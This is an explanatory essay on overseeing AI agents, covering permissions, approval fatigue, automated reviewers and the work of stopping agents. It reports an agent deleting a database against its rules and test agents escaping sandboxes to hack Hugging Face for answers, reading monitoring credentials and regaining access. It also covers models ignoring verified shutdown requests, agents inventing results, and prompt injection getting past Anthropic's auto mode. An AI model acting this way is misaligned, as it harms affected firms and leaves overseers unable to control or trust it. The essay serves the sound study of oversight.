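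The framework also separates four kinds of failure. The agenda may be wrong, someone may translate it badly into settings, the agent may not comply, or the person who inspects the results may miss the problem. At least two of these seem to have happened at PocketOS. Crane wanted a token for managing domains but had one that could delete everything, and the agent did not comply with its written rules.

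The account of where people should direct their attention is persuasive, but it includes no experiment showing that agendas work. A value such as "protect vulnerable customers" is still an instruction to a model, with the weaknesses seen in the PocketOS case. Revising the agenda after each round also works only if the firm can withstand the mistakes from early rounds. The approach is safest when permissions enforce the most important parts of the agenda and the rest covers only matters where someone can correct a mistake.

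Singapore reached similar conclusions in a framework it launched in January 2026 for organisations that deploy AI agents. Organisations should assess and limit the risks at the start, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place and help users to act responsibly, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026). The framework is voluntary, but Bird & Bird's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

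An international group of researchers, company staff and officials met in Singapore that May and recommended graduated autonomy, in which an agent starts with little freedom and gains more in stages. People would set criteria beforehand for when the agent must refer a decision to them, and high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions would still need a person's approval. Under the group's recommendations, the company that builds an agent would add permission checks, the deployer would decide which actions need fresh authorisation, and the cloud provider would supply an isolated place for the agent to run. The group describes its findings as exploratory because many of these practices are new.

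At the plumbing firm, the agent might begin by drafting schedules that the office manager enters herself. After 100 good drafts, it could move routine visits itself, and she would check every change the same evening. After 300 more good changes, she might check only a sample. The firm would also need a rule for moving the agent back a stage, for instance after any serious mistake or whenever the product builder switches to a new model.

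### Where confinement breaks

A vague goal like "keep customers happy" could justify a refund, a free boiler or an apology that admits fault. Even a clear task can become vague when the agent meets an obstacle. The PocketOS agent had a routine job, but nobody had told it what to do about mismatched credentials. A useful default is that the agent may report an obstacle or try a fix that is easy to undo, but must stop if it can only continue by using access it was not given.

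**Inherited passwords.** The quickest way to set up an agent is to let it use the owner's login, which gives it all of the owner's permissions. Huawei Cloud warns that OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, runs on the user's machine with the user's permissions, so an attacker who takes over the agent also controls the machine. An agent can also use any passwords it finds, and a firm that gives its agent only three tools may have left a dozen passwords in old emails and shared files. The firm should therefore give the agent its own account, keep it away from places where staff store passwords, and cancel unused access tokens.

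An agent's limits can widen gradually through permissions that each look sensible. The agent can't see a supplier's price, so someone gives it access to the accounts. It keeps reaching its £50 limit, so someone raises the limit to £200. After a year it might have ten permissions and a scope that nobody would have approved on the first day. In Utah, Nolla needs the state's written approval to move to the next stage, but the owner of a small firm can change an agent's access in seconds and forget about it. If permissions expired every three months unless someone renewed them, the firm would at least have to review them.

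An agent may be able to exceed its own permissions by passing work to another agent. Suppose the booking agent can edit the calendar and text customers, while the invoice agent can text customers and issue refunds. If the booking agent asks for a refund and the invoice agent trusts the request, the refund is issued even though the booking agent has no permission to issue one. It is safer to limit delegated work to the permissions both agents have, which here means texting customers. The invoice agent would then need a person's authorisation to issue the refund.

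Spending limits have the same problem. Five agents with a daily limit of £200 each can spend £1,000 between them, so the firm also needs a shared limit. A strict rule on delegation will sometimes block a refund that the customer should have had, but the office manager can approve it in a minute. It could take her much longer to recover money that the agents had sent to the wrong person.

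## Whether people can watch what agents do

Most limits on an agent leave some decisions to a person. The plumbing firm's agent hands over any visit to a customer with no heating, and it needs the office manager's approval for any refund. These rules protect customers only if she notices when a request is wrong. She may see a hundred requests a day, nearly all sensible, while also answering the phone.

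### What watching an agent demands

To approve a change to the schedule, the office manager first has to understand the agent's plan. If it asks to move a boiler service to Friday at two, she needs to know that Dan is ill, which slots the agent has already filled and what it plans to do with his other visits. She then has to judge the change itself, which can take nearly as much knowledge as making it.

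A person approving an agent's requests also has to stay alert when almost nothing goes wrong. Suppose one request in 1,000 would cause harm. At 100 requests a day, she would see a harmful one about once every two working weeks. If she approved everything unread, she would still be right 99.9% of the time, so she would have little reason to notice that she had stopped reading.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, makes it harder for people to oversee agents. So does anchoring, the tendency to agree with a suggestion more readily when it is seen before forming one's own view. An approval prompt encourages both because it presents a finished decision with a button to approve it.

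Some approval prompts also leave out information a person needs to make the decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a program's setup script. The command looks routine, but anyone who approves it is also approving whatever code the script contains.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Besides answering the agent's prompts, the developers set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the results. They found its code hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This saves a lot of time but misses cases where the agent has misunderstood the task.

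### Approval fatigue

When an agent asks for consent too often, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which researchers call approval fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with two systems, one that refers five actions a day to a person and one that refers 500. The second system's routine requests use up the attention that the person needs for a dangerous request, so the system is less safe than it looks.

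Many users switch off approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users chose to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to decide.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents how often they approved seven types of action without close review, including reading passwords and running destructive commands. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant.

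How careful developers are with code therefore seems to be a poor guide to how careful they are with an agent's actions. One reason may be that code stays on the screen to be read, while a command disappears once it runs. Developers who compared the old and new code line by line were more careful with four of the seven types of action, possibly because they had something concrete to check.

Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. This suggests that sending staff more warnings will achieve little, though it is not good evidence that awareness makes people careless. All these figures are self-reported, and the sample was not representative.

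High approval rates are weaker evidence of fatigue than they seem. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, but a perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of the requests were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which is more informative because it shows that they read some requests critically. However, a plan is also more likely than a single command to contain something to disagree with. Testing whether people would catch a dangerous request requires showing them one.

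### The irony of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* argues that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less the operator knows about the current situation. The operator still has to take over in the rare cases the machine can't handle, which are the hardest ones and the ones the operator is least prepared for.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this to AI agents. Mitchell and Ghosh also wrote the earlier case against fully autonomous agents, which relied on people keeping some control. The new argument is that keeping a person in the loop is much harder than it sounds:

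1. Agents make costly mistakes that neither testing beforehand nor checking the final output can reliably catch, so somebody has to watch them while they work.
2. Watching well requires sustained attention, an up-to-date picture of what the agent is doing, and expertise in the task.
3. Using agents wears all of these down.
4. Developers may then train agents on the approvals of tired people, which would reward agents for being easy to approve.
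5. So developers and deployers should design agents and jobs around what overseers need, and treat this as seriously as the agent's abilities.

The first two steps of the argument are fairly well supported. An agent can take so many sequences of actions that nobody can test them all, and some actions do damage before the agent produces a final output. The survey by Wu and colleagues supports the claim about effort. Half the developers both agreed that agents had reduced their workload and rated at least five of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding.

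The evidence for the third step is more mixed. The best evidence on lost skills comes from colonoscopy, where AI systems can highlight suspicious growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

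If the effect is real, it is large considering the period was only three months. But the study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop. It also measured how well doctors worked without AI, which is related to but not the same as how well they would catch an AI's mistakes.

Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and several personal accounts of boredom and inattention. The brain measurements are weak support because nobody has shown that they predict how well a person oversees an agent. The personal accounts make fatigue believable but don't show how common it is.

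The fourth step is hypothetical. Suppose the plumbing firm's agent can end a job with one of two messages. One reads "All four visits moved." In the other, the agent says it moved three visits and is unsure about the fourth because of a note about a baby. A tired office manager will approve the first message faster. If the product builder counts quick approvals as successes and trains the agent on them, it will learn to write more messages like the first.

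This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers reward approval and approval no longer depends on whether the work was good. Mitchell and colleagues cite related findings, including that users prefer and trust models that flatter them, and that agents sometimes conceal failure by inventing files or results. These findings make the loop plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues report no experiment in which training on tired people's approvals made an agent harder to oversee. A developer could weaken the loop by training on results that software can check, or by having rested experts review a sample of the approvals.

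### Keeping overseers alert

Mitchell and colleagues collected remedies from research on automation, medicine and interface design, and added a few of their own. The table applies some of these remedies to the plumbing firm.

| Remedy | At the plumbing firm |
|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the suggestion | The office manager chooses a slot for an urgent visit, and only then sees the agent's choice |
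| Reviewing in batches | She sees all of Thursday's changes beside the old schedule, in place of a dozen separate prompts |
| Planted errors | Once a week, the software shows her a deliberately bad change, which can never take effect, and records whether she rejects it |
| Practice without the agent | She schedules one day a month by hand |
| Breaks and rotation | She and a colleague take turns at reviewing |
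| Separate roles | Whoever approves refunds has no target for how many jobs the agent completes |

Planted errors are the most informative of these, because they measure whether the person is still checking. Airports do something similar by inserting images of weapons into baggage scans. At one planted error a week, though, a small firm would need about five months to plant 20, and if the office manager caught 16 of them, her true detection rate could still be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge staff.

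Most of the remedies take time that the firm hoped to save. Users also tend to dislike designs that make them think before they accept a suggestion, even when the designs reduce over-reliance. A product builder that adopts them may lose customers to one that doesn't. Mitchell and colleagues make a reasonable case for the full set of remedies, but they did not test it on people who oversee agents.

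Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations and logs would help but not solve the problem, because a tired person will not read them closely, explanations can be wrong, and even a good interface cannot fix an exhausting shift. This seems right, although the finding about developers who compare versions of code suggests that a better display can help a good deal.

Others expect human oversight to become unnecessary as developers get better at making AI do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this has not happened yet and that rules already require oversight. They add that training on human preferences cannot be the solution if the preferences come from people who have stopped paying attention. These are good reasons not to abandon oversight now, but Mitchell and colleagues do not address the more modest proposal that an automated reviewer might already do better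 than a tired person.

The remaining objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a long plan. They also think agents are improving too quickly for people to adjust. Researchers can measure how people adapt, and Anthropic has published some of the best data on it.

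### How experienced users watch

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but it could see only one action at a time in the 998,481 tool calls it examined from other companies' software that uses its models. Claude did most of the classifying because privacy rules prevented staff from reading the material.

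Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts to when it stops.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The increase was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, so Anthropic thinks that growing trust and more ambitious tasks explain part of it.

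Anthropic argues that users supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Beginners approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, good oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters". The Decoder, a technology news site, interpreted the same figures less favourably, concluding that experienced users give Claude more freedom but do not intervene much more often.

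Both readings fit the numbers. An interruption shows that the user was paying attention at that moment, but not that they prevented any harm. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they already had enough help. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the change in behaviour may just reflect people finding the setting that turns the prompts off.

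The experienced users were also unusual. Anthropic counted only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time it published in February had averaged about five a day. People this keen to use an agent may have trusted it more from the beginning.

Two other findings point towards neglect. In the data from other companies' software, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, and Anthropic regards its estimates of human involvement as upper limits. Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy compensated by checking actions more closely or using more safeguards, and more autonomy generally went with less checking.

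Some experienced users probably watch better than beginners, but the data cannot show how many, because Anthropic did not measure how many harmful actions each group missed. Watching and interrupting also works well only for mistakes that unfold slowly. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds, so a developer who looked away to read an email would have missed it.

### Replacing the prompts with an automated reviewer

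In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would stop asking users to approve each action. A classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous) would decide instead. In October, Anthropic said it would extend the change to most of its Claude apps on the same plans.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the system. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check, and so do edits inside the user's project. A classifier judges the rest in two stages. A quick filter checks each action and flags it when in doubt, and a slower check reconsiders anything flagged. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk it into a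 bad decision. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

The main test compared auto mode with people. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and had them do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. Anthropic then checked whether auto mode would have blocked the same commands. The published totals imply the following breakdown.

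| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89% for auto mode. The share the testers refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This is the clearest evidence of approval fatigue so far, and it supports much of what Mitchell and colleagues say about attention.

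The table also shows that the testers would have added very little as a second check. Requiring both the tester and auto mode to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode stopped alone. The testers caught about 5% of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, a lower rate than on the others, so those commands seem to have been hard for people too.

It is less clear how far the result applies to people at work. The testers had no data of their own to lose, so they may have cared less than a developer whose database was at risk. But they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. The test also had people answer a stream of prompts, the arrangement that Mitchell and colleagues think is broken. It did not include batch review, breaks or any of their other remedies.

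A classifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command, so the rate of false alarms matters too. Anthropic's August article doesn't give a false-alarm rate for this test. Its earlier account reported that the full system blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions among 10,000 real actions by its own staff. That version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped what a user wanted, although with so few cases the true figure could be roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic wrote then that for someone who carefully reviews every action, switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression".

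In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested an early version in April. It missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped, but the test tasks were deliberately ambiguous and differ a lot from ordinary work.

Anthropic supported its decision with three other pieces of evidence:

- **Real sessions.** Anthropic examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had already flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users had chosen their own mode, so differences between the users or their tasks could explain part of the gap.
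- **Invented attacks.** Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo kept some of the attacks secret from Anthropic, which makes the improvement more credible.
- **Prompt injection.** This is an attack that hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 such scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode.

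The last result comes from only 72 different scenarios, so auto mode could still fail on up to about 4% of similar ones. Even without auto mode, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the models themselves account for most of the protection.

Anthropic designed or commissioned all of this evidence, and it gains if people let Claude work longer. It reports that users of auto mode in its business plans complete about 25% more code changes. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide that only enormous flaws in the test could reverse it, so auto mode very probably does better than an ordinary user clicking through prompts.

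### What still gets through

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that conclusion but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would have gone ahead. He worries more about prompt injection than about accidents, and wants more independent confirmation before he believes that Anthropic has solved it. He gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download a second package before running its tests. If the second package steals data, the agent's request to download it would look like a normal part of the job.

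Willison would rather run agents where they cannot reach data or tools that could do harm. His case grew stronger later that month, when the security researcher Johann Rehberger got malicious code past auto mode in most of his attempts, as Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. However, Crosley notes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the success rates come from samples of only five runs. Unlike accidents, which happen at some average rate, an attacker can keep trying until something works and then use it on everyone. A reviewer that stops 89% of accidents may therefore be very useful but still give little protection against a determined attacker.

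The amount of harm that gets past review also depends on how much people use agents. Suppose an agent attempts something dangerous once in 1,000 actions. If its reviewer catches 13.6% of these attempts, one gets through about every 1,160 actions. If the reviewer catches 89%, one gets through about every 9,100. That is nearly eight times safer per action, but if people then gave agents eight times as much work, about as much harm would get through as before. People might do this, since part of the appeal of auto mode is that it lets agents run for hours.

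Automated review also depends on being able to tell what an agent is doing. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who does roughly this. He usually has three or four sessions running in auto mode and checks on them when he needs to, but he returns to manual review when the work affects other teams.

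The plumbing firm could use a classifier to choose which of the agent's actions the office manager reviews. Suppose the agent takes 200 actions a day, one of which is harmful, and she has time to study 20 of them properly. If she picks 20 at random, she has a 10% chance of seeing the harmful one. If the classifier sends her the 20 most doubtful and catches harmful actions as often as auto mode did in Anthropic's test, her chance is 89%. She would still have to recognise the mistake. The 20 would include the hardest decisions of the day, so she would need enough recent scheduling experience of her own to spot a bad one.

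## What it takes to stop an agent

When an agent goes wrong, someone has to notice the problem, decide to stop the agent, halt it, confirm that every copy has halted, and undo the effects. Suppose the plumbing firm's agent has misread a date and is texting customers the wrong time, one after another. The office manager might read a puzzled reply from a customer, accept that the rest of the afternoon's scheduling won't get done, cancel the agent's access to the texting service, check that no second session is running, and send corrections.

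The first three steps are a race against the damage:

time to notice + time to decide + time to halt < time until irreversible harm

The time it takes to stop an agent starts when the agent goes wrong, which may be long before anyone raises an alarm. If the agent sends a text every minute and the first customer complains after 20 minutes, a stop button that works in one second can't prevent the first 20 texts. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds, which is too fast for a person to stop. But a deployer can often lengthen the time before the harm becomes permanent. If a hosting company kept deleted data for 48 hours before erasing it, its customer would have two days to notice the mistake.

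### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes, which are sealed-off virtual computers, and switched off some safeguards to see the full extent of what the models could do. The agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, left each other messages through a shared service, and went to Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents were involved between 7 and 13 July.

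People at OpenAI had several chances to stop them. The table follows their decisions, as OpenAI describes them in its technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Around this date, a team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | Let the work continue |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
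| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to a shared service | Rebuilt the service and closed the routes they knew about |
| 7 July | The fixes were in place | Resumed the tests |
| 10–13 July | Nothing of the intrusion into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC | Began stopping the test at 17:37 UTC |
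| 20 July | Evidence linked the agents to Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face and blocked the test from running |
| 23 July | The research model belonged to a family of related models | Reported all work with that family shut down |
| 25 July | Other models derived from the research model | Ended all training and use of the research model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | One more version from the family was still running | Shut it down |

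Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, describe this as 64 days of operational failures. They object to the word "rogue" and want the official investigations to start from management's decisions. The chronology mostly supports them on the narrower question of why stopping took so long.

### Where stopping failed

The early failures were mainly failures to decide whether the work should stop. Staff noticed something wrong three times before the intrusion, and each time the work continued or soon restarted. If OpenAI had stopped on 27 June, that would have been 13 days before the agents started using stolen Hugging Face credentials.

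The June decision is easier to understand because agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so anyone who saw an attack during the test could easily assume it was part of the exercise. Information also failed to reach the leaders who handled the July outage. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although another team had seen an agent using it in May.

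Stopping a system achieves little if people restart it before they understand why it misbehaved. Resuming the tests on 7 July was probably the most damaging decision. The responders had treated the problem as a set of security holes and closed the ones they knew about. But OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when agents had the first message board, and rebuilding the service did not change what the model had learned. The agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

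OpenAI failed to notice the intrusion while it was happening. Hugging Face found the break-in on its own and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the comparison is biased in their favor.

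On 19 July, the first attempt to stop the test came five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In that time, the agents broke further into OpenAI's systems. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool. An agent that can access the monitoring tool may be able to delay the first step as well as the third.

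Confirming that everything had stopped took another ten days. A model is a file that can run on many machines at once, and developers save versions of it during training and build other models from it. Agents also leave things behind, and OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. On 19 July, agents running on a different model had found material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access. If the plumbing firm has to stop its agent, someone will need to cancel the agent's access tokens and look for scheduled jobs and second sessions, as well as close the chat window.

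Some of the harm could not be undone. OpenAI rebuilt the systems the agents had compromised, and Hugging Face could replace stolen passwords. But the agents had downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private test data into a public dataset, where anyone could have seen it.

Most of this account comes from OpenAI. The company commissioned a review by METR and Redwood Research, the safety group where Greenblatt works, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warnings in May and June and the slow shutdown at the end of July. OpenAI's admissions are fairly credible because a company has little reason to invent its own mistakes, though it has more reason to leave some out.

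### A default of stopping

In June, OpenAI's default was to continue the work, and someone had to make a case for stopping. Now, responders who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI is also building tools that end a test if nobody answers, and it eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown with no person involved.

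The new rule would have made a difference on 19 July. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so a pause could have come by about 13:03 UTC, roughly 100 minutes before the agents read the stored secrets at 14:43.

False alarms make pausing expensive. Suppose a pause costs £10,000 in idle computers and staff time, and one severe alert in 50 is genuine. Each genuine problem that the rule catches would then cost £500,000 in pauses. That is cheap compared with a break-in at another company, but absurd for a misplaced boiler service. Longer pauses cost far more. After the incident, OpenAI halted part of the training of its newest models, and in late August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold.

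### Asking an agent to stop

A deployer can stop an agent from outside by ending the program and cancelling its permissions, or can send it a message telling it to stop. A message lets the agent tidy up first, but it works only if the agent complies.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents stop when asked. The researchers took recordings of agents at work, inserted a request to stop at various points, and looked at what seven models did next. The requests included "stop now", a notice that the task was cancelled, and a warning that the budget was nearly gone. Each model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of programming tasks, 1.4% on real conversations with developers, and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks.

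Without the signature check, the models did much worse on most tests. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake stop requests in files that the agents read while working, and the right response to these was to carry on. The table gives the results on Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Ignored a real request, signature check available | Ignored a real request, no check | Obeyed a fake request, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
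| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A model that readily obeys its operator also tends to obey strangers if it can't check who is giving the instructions. Anyone who could add a sentence to a customer's email could then switch off the plumbing firm's agent.

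Some models verified the request and continued anyway. Kimi K3 postponed one shutdown, saying its fix was "complete and unsubmitted", and treated a budget warning as a reason to hurry. These explanations may be no more reliable than the PocketOS agent's. A model counted as having "ignored" a request even if it issued only one more command, and in the Terminal-Bench tests the researchers did not run those commands, so the figures don't show that an agent would have kept going for long.

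The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about catastrophes from such results. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which three of 13 models avoided a shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time to finish some maths problems. Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad concludes that the models were mostly handling unclear instructions, and that nobody has shown they would resist a clear, well-explained request when the stakes were high.

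The low rates in the *ShutdownMod* tests with a signature check fit that view fairly well, although the refusals after verification do not. Even a small rate matters when there are many agents. If 1,200 agents each ignored a stop request 0.3% of the time, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, about four would keep going. Anyone who needs all of them to stop should end the programs from outside.

### The off-switch game

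People can stop an agent from outside only if it has not interfered with the off switch. An agent with a fixed goal has a reason to interfere, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when an agent would prefer to leave the switch alone.

In their game, a robot has three choices about a possible action. It can act at once, bypassing the person in charge. It can propose the action and wait, in which case the person either allows it or switches the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot's objective is to do whatever is best for the person, but it is unsure what that is.

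Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.8, and −30 with probability 0.2.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Wait for a perfect judge | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 |

A perfect judge allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, so the robot keeps the gain and avoids the loss. The off switch is worth 6 to the robot, so disabling it would be a mistake by the robot's own standards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and that it strictly gains whenever it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

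Real judges make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, the robot gets the +10 only when the person correctly allows a good action and suffers the −30 when the person wrongly allows a bad one:

value of waiting = 0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.2 × (−30) × e = 8 − 14e

This is more than the 2 from acting at once as long as e is below 6/14, or about 43%, so it is worth consulting even a judge who is only slightly better than a coin toss.

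The result depends heavily on how unsure the robot is. If it were 99% sure that the action was good, acting at once would be worth 9.6 and waiting would be worth 9.9 − 10.2e, so it would defer only to someone who erred less than about 3% of the time. Refusing to defer can be the right policy, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But an agent that is confident and wrong will reason the same way.

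Anthropic's testers erred differently from the judge in this formula. They approved nearly everything and caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. If a judge allows every good action and blocks 13.6% of bad ones, waiting is worth about 2.8, only 0.8 more than acting at once. A small delay could cancel that gain.

### Objections to the game

The game assumes that the robot loses nothing by asking the person. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, note that earlier work showed the main results need this assumption. The original game also has only one decision, and the person is the robot's only source of information about what is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that if there were other sources, the robot might do better to disable the switch, consult those sources, and then decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017)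 extends the model to any pattern of beliefs and human error, on the grounds that the original's assumptions about both are usually unrealistic.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises Ryan Carey's objection that a robot can have the right aim but start from the wrong beliefs. Suppose the true chance that the action is good is 80%, the robot believes it is 99%, and the judge errs 10% of the time. Because nothing in the game corrects the robot's belief before it acts, it will act alone and get 2 on average, when deferring would have brought 6.6.

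Garber and colleagues raise the more basic problem that the agent may know things the person does not. In their example, an agent has code that would delete files for a user. Only the user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the agent knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
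|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs the old version** | +3 | −5 |
| **Computer runs the new version** | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on the old version and agree on the new one, for an average of 1. If the agent runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. So even when the agent and the user have exactly the same goals and the user is perfectly rational, the agent does best by sometimes acting without asking. Giving the user more information can make the best agent ask less often.

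The problem disappears if the agent can tell the user everything it knows, since the user can then make every decision. This is a good reason to include the agent's evidence in approval prompts. Doing so gets harder as agents become more general, because an agent may have read 500 documents, and no one will read a prompt that contains them all.

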